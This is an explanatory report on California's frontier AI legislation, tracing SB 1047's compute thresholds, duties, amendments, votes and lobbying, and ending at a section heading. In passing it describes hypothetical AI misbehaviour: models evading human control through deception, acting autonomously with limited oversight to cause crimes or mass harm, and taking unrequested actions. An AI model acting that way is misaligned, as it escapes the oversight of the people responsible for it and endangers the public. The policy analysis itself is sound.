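# California's Frontier AI Bills, from SB 1047 to SB 53 and After

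## Background: frontier models, state law and the ways to regulate a developer

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, which aimed to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The California Legislature passed the first, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, to keep the ability to shut a model down, and to undergo yearly audits. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed the second, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents to the state. The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

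Bills of this type are rare. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the states' 2025 sessions, of which only a dozen were AI safety bills and 320 were about deepfakes. State AI bills more often target deployers, the businesses that use an AI tool in dealing with their customers. Wiener's two bills put the duties on developers, the companies that train the models.

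### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are familiar examples. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples include enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. Later definitions often don't mention danger. The safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, for example, use the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) compares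 several such definitions and finds no agreed one.

None of these wordings would work in a statute, as Anderljung and colleagues conceded about their own. A developer needs to know whether the law applies, preferably before it spends the money to train a model, and dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of computing that goes into training, which can be measured.

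Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the size of a model's errors on its training task, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. Compute does not measure danger directly, however. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also gives practical reasons for basing a threshold on compute. A company can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Under the paper's optimistic assumptions about chip rental, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in computing, and one of 10^25 costs about $7 million.

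The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to compute the corrections takes about four more. That gives the usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

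At 6 operations per parameter per token, training a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26, operations. This is just above the 10^26 threshold that SB 53 and several other rules use.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the rule against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The parameter count should include only the parameters that are active for each token, and many large models use only a fraction of theirs at a time. If the trillion-parameter model above used 100 billion parameters per token, its total would fall to about 10^25.

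A regulator who distrusts a company's account of its model can estimate the number of operations used in training from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they reached. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

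A statute still has to specify which computation counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on broad data, because developers fine-tune a model many times afterwards and re-measuring each version would be a great burden. The EU AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave out experimental branches that the developer discards.

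Even defenders of compute as a proxy for risk call it crude. Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is loose. They want the compute threshold to serve as a first filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look, with testing then determining what safeguards each one needs.

These links have weakened further since 2024. In an essay, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, and writers from Google DeepMind compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that received extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The score on a hard science test rose from 48% to 77%, though the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and the essay calls its estimates best guesses. A small model can also learn by imitating a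 large one, and the usual count then leaves out the large model's training. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a model that works longer on each answer might match one with a hundred times its training compute, and that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the federal order of 2023 ignore this computing after training.

This is a serious problem for any law that uses the threshold to judge how dangerous a model is. It matters less if the law uses the threshold only to select which companies have to answer questions, since the biggest spenders on training will probably keep producing the strongest models. As one remedy, the Epoch essay suggests regulating the organisation as well as the model. SB 53 does something like this by reserving its heavier duties for developers with large revenues.

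Epoch AI also estimates that xAI's Grok 4 has already passed the 10^26 line, at about 5 × 10^26. On the available estimates, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is wrong to put the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

### What a legislature can require

The mildest tool is disclosure, in which a company publishes information for outsiders to judge, as listed companies do when they file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Incident reporting is narrower and faster because a particular event triggers it. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers of the largest models to report serious incidents. Whistleblower protection shields employees who reveal what the company would rather not report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities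 fraud.

Anderljung and colleagues classify these measures as ways to give regulators visibility. The measures cost little and leave engineering decisions to the company's engineers, but they depend heavily on what the company chooses to write down. Brookings asks whether transparency reports will eventually become boilerplate.

Outside audits address that weakness. An independent accounting firm examines a listed company's books every year, and a safety auditor could likewise examine a developer's tests and safeguards. But accountants audit against settled standards, while in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues still listed the creation of safety standards among the things frontier regulation needed.

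A legislature can also regulate conduct directly. A duty of reasonable care requires a company to take the precautions that a reasonably careful company would take in the same circumstances, and makes it liable if it fails to and someone is harmed as a result. A trucking company that skips brake inspections and then causes a crash will probably have to pay damages, even if no rule specified how often to inspect. The standard rises as industry practice improves, which is useful in a field that changes every few months. The drawback is that a developer may not find out whether it did enough until a judge or jury decides years later.

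A requirement to have a shutdown capability is far more specific. Federal rules require a nuclear power plant to have systems that can shut down the reactor, regardless of how likely the operator thinks they are to be needed. An AI developer would similarly need to be able to stop training a model and stop running it. This is straightforward on the developer's own machines but much harder once other people have copies of the model.

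Under a licensing regime, an AI developer would need a regulator's permission before proceeding, just as a drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new medicine in the United States. Anderljung and colleagues raised licensing as an option for deploying frontier models and potentially for developing them, but warned of overregulation. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 included a licensing requirement. A presidential order of June 2026 forbids federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products, as Defense One (2026) reported.

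### Before harm, after harm, and who goes to court

Most of these duties apply before anything has gone wrong. A developer that fails to publish a required document has broken the law even if its model never hurts anyone. Liability, by contrast, applies after an injury, when a court decides who pays for it. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in a negligence suit after an accident, but a legislature can also write it into a statute as an ongoing duty.

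Whether a law applies before or after harm affects the choice of threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that liability after the fact should not depend on training compute, which seems right, since a person harmed by a small model is no less injured. Timing matters even more for catastrophes, where supporters of duties before harm have their best argument. The threat of damages deters a company that expects to be around to pay them, but a disaster that costs tens of billions of dollars could exceed the developer's total assets. Opponents can reply that duties before harm impose costs on every developer to prevent events that may never happen.

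Legislators also choose who may sue. A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the government for breaking a statute, without a criminal conviction. The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, asks a court to impose it and generally does not have to show that anyone suffered a loss. SB 53 uses civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In a private lawsuit, the injured person seeks compensation and has to prove both the injury and its cause. Some statutes expressly let private parties sue over violations. Others leave enforcement to the Attorney General alone, so it depends heavily on that office's budget and priorities. Even then, a person hurt by a company's carelessness can usually bring an ordinary negligence claim.

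### How a California bill becomes law, and why other states feel it

The California Legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. A member introduces a bill, which goes first to one or more policy committees. These committees hear witnesses and often require amendments before they approve a bill. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the Appropriations Committee. That committee can place expensive bills on its "suspense file" and decide them in a batch at a single hearing, where many bills fail or are amended with little public explanation. Bills that pass go to a vote of the full house, where most need a majority of all members, which is 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly.

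The second house repeats the process. If it amends the bill, the first house has to vote again on the changes. The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it or lets it become law without a signature. He has about a month to decide on bills that arrive at the end of the session. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the Legislature has not done so for more than four decades, so in practice a bill's author negotiates with the governor while the bill moves through the Legislature.

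California's laws can affect how companies behave well beyond the state. Most of the major AI companies operate in California, and Brookings argues that they are unlikely to keep one set of safety practices there and another elsewhere, so the state's rule becomes a national one in effect. It cites California's consumer privacy law as a precedent. Similarly, companies adopt European rules worldwide because that is simpler than running two systems. The argument is stronger for some duties than for others. People in Ohio can read a safety document posted on a public website, but a right to sue in a California court may do little for them.

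Congress can override state AI laws, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over state law. This is called federal preemption. Congress can preempt expressly, by barring states from legislating on a subject. Courts can also find preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one, or where federal regulation leaves no room for state rules. An executive order does not by itself repeal a state statute. The usual argument for preemption is that a "patchwork" of fifty state regimes would be costly to follow, and MultiState notes that states can weaken that argument by aligning their laws.

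Courts also read the Constitution as restricting state laws that unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), includes the related complaint that some state AI laws regulate beyond state borders.

### The federal rules in early 2024

In early 2024, a state law on frontier models had little federal law to conflict with. Congress had passed no statute on these models, and developers' safety practices rested largely on voluntary commitments. The main binding instrument was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) counts over 100 tasks in the order for more than 50 federal entities. Section 4.2 was the part that bound developers, and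 as the Mercatus Center points out, it drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War defence law.

Under that section, companies had to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report how they protected a model's weights, the parameter values a thief would need to copy it. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model. The order gave no agency the power to block a release, even if a company reported an alarming test result.

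Also, no model known to the public at the time exceeded the threshold. The first to do so in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Trump had already rescinded the order on 20 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

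## What SB 1047 required, February to August 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. The bill used the order's figure of 10^26 operations but attached much heavier duties to it. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve printed versions of the bill. The last is the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses approved and Newsom vetoed.

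### Covered models and critical harm

SB 1047 defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer estimated the cost itself, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A company that owned its chips therefore had to price the training run as if it had rented them.

In 2024 the cost condition was probably the harder one to meet. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic figure of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to perform about 1.4 × 10^26 before the bill applied. If the price of computing had then halved, that threshold would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the required number of operations by regulation, but the $100 million could change only with inflation. As the blogger thezvi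 pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047*, the agency could therefore exempt models that cost more than this but could not extend the bill to cheaper ones. The text did not specify whether computing spent on synthetic data or discarded experiments counted towards the total.

A company that trained an existing covered model further (fine-tuning) became the developer of a new one if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, that many operations cost about $21 million, so for fine-tuning the operations count was the harder condition to meet. A start-up that spent $200,000 adapting another company's model for legal work had no duties as a developer.

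The original developer also had to consider copies of its model, which the bill called covered model derivatives. These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The clause on fine-tuned copies covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, so under its literal wording a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, since the developer's tests had to consider fine-tuning regardless of its cost. A court might well have disregarded the $10 million threshold, because the bill directed courts to construe it liberally.

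Nearly all of the developer's duties referred to critical harm. The term meant any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the model either carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
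- A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity.

The bill did not define mass casualties, and the last item left open which other harms were comparable. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The word "ordinary" narrowed this exclusion. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable bioweapon recipe would still fall under the bill, even though each paper was public. The bill also excluded harm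 caused by a larger piece of software if the covered model inside it had not materially contributed to the harm.

### Before training

Before starting the initial training of a covered model, a developer had to meet several requirements, chiefly writing a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would fulfill the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

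The protocol had to set out a testing procedure and explain how that procedure accounted for changes people might later make to the model, such as removing its safeguards. It had to describe the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down, and state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the protocol every year.

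The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of its safety and security protocol. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version. After a material change, the developer would have had 30 days to publish the new text.

The developer also had to take reasonable cybersecurity measures against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. These had to account for "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-resourced attackers such as state hacking groups.

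Full shutdown capability meant that the developer could promptly stop training the model and stop running every copy it controlled. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. In its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection emphasized to open-source developers that their downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. The bill also gave no official direct control over shutdowns. The developer wrote the conditions for a shutdown into its own protocol, and before carrying one out it had to consider whether critical infrastructure depended on the model.

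### Before use or release

More duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything other than training, evaluation or compliance with the law. This wording covered in-house use. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had complained that the bill left the position of companies with in-house models unclear. Under the enrolled text, a laboratory would have had to complete the same steps before using an unreleased model to write its everyday software as before a public launch.

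The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. Logs of what an AI agent did on a customer's computer might have made this tracing possible.

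The bill's one outright prohibition barred a developer from releasing or using a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the Attorney General could challenge that judgment in court.

The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

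- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

None of them was conclusive. Matching the rest of the industry would have helped a developer's defence without guaranteeing that it won.

### Audits, compliance statements and incident reports

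From 1 January 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have full access to unredacted material and would assess the developer's internal controls and its compliance with all the duties before training and release. The audit report had to list any violations. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

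The audits would have become compulsory a year before the Government Operations Agency's deadline for issuing binding rules for them, 1 January 2027. Until the agency issued those rules, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to go by.

The developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model or putting it to use, and every year after. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. In the statement, the developer had to assess what critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and how likely those harms were even if it followed the protocol. The developer also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance.

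The developer had to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The clock started when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of these ways:

- A covered model or derivative autonomously engaged in behaviour that no user had requested.
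- Someone stole, misused or gained unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped or got out by accident.
- Technical or administrative controls failed critically, including the controls that limited changes to the model.
- Someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The first three kinds of incident did not require actual damage, but unrequested behaviour alone was not enough. If an AI agent sent an email that nobody had asked for, the developer would have had to report it only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. Because the increase in risk had to be demonstrable, companies would have had some room to decide that an event did not count.

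These duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The exception covered only work under that contract, so a company could not exempt a commercial model by also selling it to the Pentagon.

### Cloud operators and whistleblowers

The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. It defined a cluster as a set of machines connected by fast data-centre networking, with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 Nvidia H100s would meet that threshold, enough to train a covered model in a month or two.

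The operator of such a cluster needed written procedures for any customer that used enough computing to train a covered model. It had to collect the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to log internet addresses and access times, keep records for seven years, and recheck the information each time the customer used that much computing again. Banks have similar "know your customer" duties. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models.

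Under the whistleblower rules, a developer could not stop an employee from reporting to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state employment law, or retaliate afterwards. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was violating its safety duties or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the second case, the rules reached further than the rest of the bill, because they applied even if the model was not a covered model and the employer was not breaking any law. They also protected contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

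Developers also had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who used it would receive monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company had to share each report with the officers and directors not implicated in it. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction.

### The Board of Frontier Models and CalCompute

The Government Operations Agency would have written the rules, but a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them before they took effect. The governor would appoint five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the remaining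 two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry member could not own shares in a company that trained covered models.

Each year from 2027, the agency was to update the compute thresholds, issue binding rules for audits, and publish guidance on preventing critical harm. Developers had to consider this guidance, along with federal guidance and industry practice, but it was not binding.

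CalCompute was a plan for a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, for researchers and others who could not afford large-scale computing. The bill set up a consortium of 14 people to write a framework for the cluster by 1 January 2026, but did not build or fund the cluster itself. Even this step depended on the Legislature first setting aside money in a budget.

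### When the Attorney General could sue

The Attorney General could bring a civil action for any violation of the act, but the available remedies depended on what the violation had led to.

The large civil penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The violation also had to occur on or after 1 January 2026. The bill capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and at 30% for each later one. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, which is the bottom of the range, the maximum works out as follows:

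first violation: 10% × $100 million = $10 million

each later violation: 30% × $100 million = $30 million

Three violations could have cost the developer up to $70 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for each later one. The calculation used market prices at the time of training, so the penalty would not have shrunk as chips became cheaper. The penalty for a fine-tuner is less clear. If only its own computing counted, a company that had spent $21 million on fine-tuning would have faced at most about $2.1 million for a first violation.

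These sums are small compared with the $500 million in damage that counted as a critical harm, since even the $10 million maximum is only 2% of that. After a disaster, the more important remedies would have been monetary and punitive damages, which the Attorney General could also seek. The bill voided contract terms that passed this liability on to customers, and it directed courts to disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid paying.

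SB 1047 did not require harm or imminent risk for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop. If a developer had never written a protocol and nothing bad had happened, the Attorney General could not have collected the percentage penalty but could have asked a judge to order the company to write one. The judge might well have refused. Calvin says that California law allows an injunction only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, which would be hard to show for missing paperwork. In practice, a company that published late or skipped an audit would often have faced no fine.

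Cloud operators and auditors were more exposed because they could be fined even if nobody was in danger. The fines were up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. For auditors, they applied mainly to intentional or reckless violations.

The bill did not create a general right for private citizens to sue, but it left ordinary negligence claims alone.

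### What changed between versions

Early versions of the bill exempted safer models from most of its duties. This "limited duty exemption", which appears in a text in the legislative database LegiPlex, depended on whether a model had or might come close to having a hazardous capability. The Assembly privacy committee's amendments in June removed the exemption, so every covered model would have been subject to all the duties.

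In August the changes mostly went the other way. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on 7 August and released it on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3, with a long list of amendments from Wiener. The amendments appeared in print on 19 August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

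The most visible loss was the Frontier Model Division. While the bill was in the Senate, the Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described it as a state entity that would oversee the development of powerful models. By June, the Division was to review developers' certifications every year, accredit auditors, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, publish anonymised safety reports and fund itself through fees. The August amendments removed it from the bill and gave its work on thresholds, safety guidance and audit rules to the Government Operations Agency.

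Without the Division, no state office would have had the specific job of reading what the companies filed. The Attorney General would have had to spot violations with the help of auditors and whistleblowers. The bill had previously required developers to send their protocols and audit reports to the Division. It then required them to publish redacted copies, so journalists and rival companies could have read them too.

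The perjury penalty had applied to the yearly certification of compliance. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath or its legal equivalent, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have qualified, but an executive who knowingly signed a false certification could have been prosecuted. The August text replaced the certification with an unsworn statement. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes the result as civil penalties only. Calvin gives a more careful account, in which the bill created no new crime but existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied. If he is right, the change reduced the signing officer's legal risk for a knowingly false statement but did not remove it.

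The August amendments also changed the standard developers had to meet, from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk to "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk. If a developer tested a model thoroughly and the model later helped with an attack by a route nobody had foreseen, someone could argue under the old wording that the developer's protocol had never provided the required assurance. Under the new wording, the developer would have a good defence if other careful companies would have missed the problem too. Brookings thought reasonable assurance was probably the stricter standard, but noted that courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. It expected the change to bring somewhat less rigour on safety in exchange for more legal certainty, which seems fair.

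In June, as the Assembly privacy committee summarised the bill, the Attorney General could seek injunctions, damages and court-ordered shutdowns only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but could seek civil penalties without that condition. The August amendments more or less reversed this. They limited the penalties on developers to cases of harm or imminent risk, and left injunctions to the ordinary rules of California law. They also deleted the express references to shutting down a model or destroying its weights. A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown, since the final text allowed injunctions and any other relief the court considered appropriate. The state mainly lost the power to fine a developer for a violation that had not yet endangered anyone.

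The base for calculating the penalty also changed. In June it was the cost of developing the model, excluding labour but potentially including data and other expenses. The final text used only the market price of the training compute, which was easier to calculate and probably lower.

The audit requirement changed more between June and the final text than summaries of the August amendments suggest. Under the June version, beginning in 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model, so an auditor could have delayed a launch by refusing the certificate. The enrolled text required audits beginning in 2026 but dropped the certificate. A bad report would have embarrassed the company and alerted the Attorney General without automatically blocking the model's use or release.

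The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and Calvin also record some smaller changes:

| Provision | Earlier version | Enrolled text | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost | Also a cost above $10 million, which no agency could lower | Small projects that adapt open models stay outside the bill |
| Choice of tests | The protocol names specific tests before training | The protocol describes a procedure; the developer records specific tests before use or release | Developers can design tests after they see what the model can do |
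| Crimes by autonomous models | Serious or violent felonies | Any Penal Code crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Critical harm covers more kinds of conduct |
| Prices | Developers and cloud operators publish uniform price lists | No requirement | Companies can go on negotiating prices privately |
| Contractors' whistleblowing | Contractors run their own internal programmes | Contractors' staff can use the developer's channel | Less administration for small contractors |
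| Board of Frontier Models | Five members | Nine members | More seats for technical and security experts |

### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. That version still included a Frontier Model Division and a perjury penalty, and none of the three Senate committees that voted on it had recorded a vote against it. Opposition grew in the Assembly. The privacy committee approved the bill by 8 to 0 in June, the Judiciary Committee by 9 to 1 in July and the Appropriations Committee by 11 to 3 in August, according to FastDemocracy.

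The full Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Another 15 members did not vote. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on 29 August by 30 to 9.

The bill comfortably exceeded the simple majority it needed in each house. The Senate's 30 votes also exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Assembly's 48 were six short of the required 54. The Legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September.

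## The campaign over SB 1047 and the veto, 2024

By the time SB 1047 reached Newsom on 9 September 2024, supporters and opponents had been writing to him for weeks. Much of their disagreement was about what the bill would do, and its text often resolves those disputes.

### The supporters

*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the bill's three sponsors, contains the fullest list of its backers. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it alongside its author. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which concentrates on catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, which organises young people; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on economic issues.

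The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies and more than 180 artists among their allies. Several unions joined, including the service workers' SEIU, the actors' SAG-AFTRA and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The National Organization for Women and a few start-ups that build or use AI, such as Notion and Imbue, also joined. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, praised the bill too. The sponsors also listed the California Legislature and 77% of California voters as members of the coalition, a loose use of the term.

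The best-known scientists in the group were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. On 7 August they wrote to the state's leaders with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the bare minimum for effective regulation. They pointed out that the bill required no licence, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had been careful.

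Late in the campaign, more than 125 Hollywood actors, directors and musicians signed a letter asking Newsom to stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The newspaper's editorial board also supported the bill.

### The opponents

Most of the large AI developers were against SB 1047. OpenAI formally opposed it on 21 August. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that California could become unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

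Venture investors argued mainly on behalf of start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a long legal critique on 2 August. Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, hosted Wiener for a debate in late July and said afterwards that he had not changed his mind.

Business associations already opposed the bill by June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. In late August eight organisations, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Bay Area Council and the R Street Institute, jointly asked Newsom to veto it (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). Their basic objection was that the bill regulated "model development instead of misuse", according to the text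 published by NetChoice (2024), another signer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature. Two national technology trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), warned of damage to innovation, the state economy and national security.

The most prominent academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of Stanford's Human-Centered AI institute, who wrote an op-ed against the bill.

On 15 August, the day the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that they admitted it was unusual for them to comment on state legislation. They said the bill would create unnecessary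 risks for California's economy "with very little public safety benefit". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed the bill shortly afterwards.

Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee and had done the most to make the technical case against the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, after seeing the amendments, and remained opposed. But they said they would support CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and they welcomed the new public reporting requirements. All three came back a year later in SB 53.

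### Anthropic before and after the amendments

In July, Anthropic sent the Legislature a "Support if Amended" letter, which amounted to a no unless the bill was changed. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, the sister organisation of one of the bill's sponsors, lists several of the changes the company wanted. In a second letter on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the company's own version.

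| What Anthropic objected to | The August text |
|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm or imminent risk | Removed for developers' fines; the Attorney General could still seek injunctions |
| The Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| References to perjury and criminal penalties | Removed |
| Know-your-customer rules for cloud operators | Kept |
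| The short deadline for incident reports | Kept at 72 hours |
| Broad whistleblower protections | Kept |

Anthropic concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask Newsom to sign. The sponsors later said that Anthropic thought the bill was good on balance. That is a fair summary, but calling the company a supporter overstates its position.

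Anthropic thought the bill's main benefit was that it would make every large developer adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some companies had no such protocol at the time, and nothing stopped the others from misdescribing theirs. Anthropic also liked that the bill tied a developer's liability after a disaster to the quality of its protocol, because this would reward protocols that worked.

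Anthropic's remaining worry was that the agency's non-binding safety guidance could become a requirement through audits, though it thought this unlikely. The bill also had the agency write binding rules for auditors, who had to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

Anthropic also warned in the letter that if a state required only transparency, a company could declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. That warning applies more directly to SB 53 than to SB 1047.

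### Would it have hurt start-ups?

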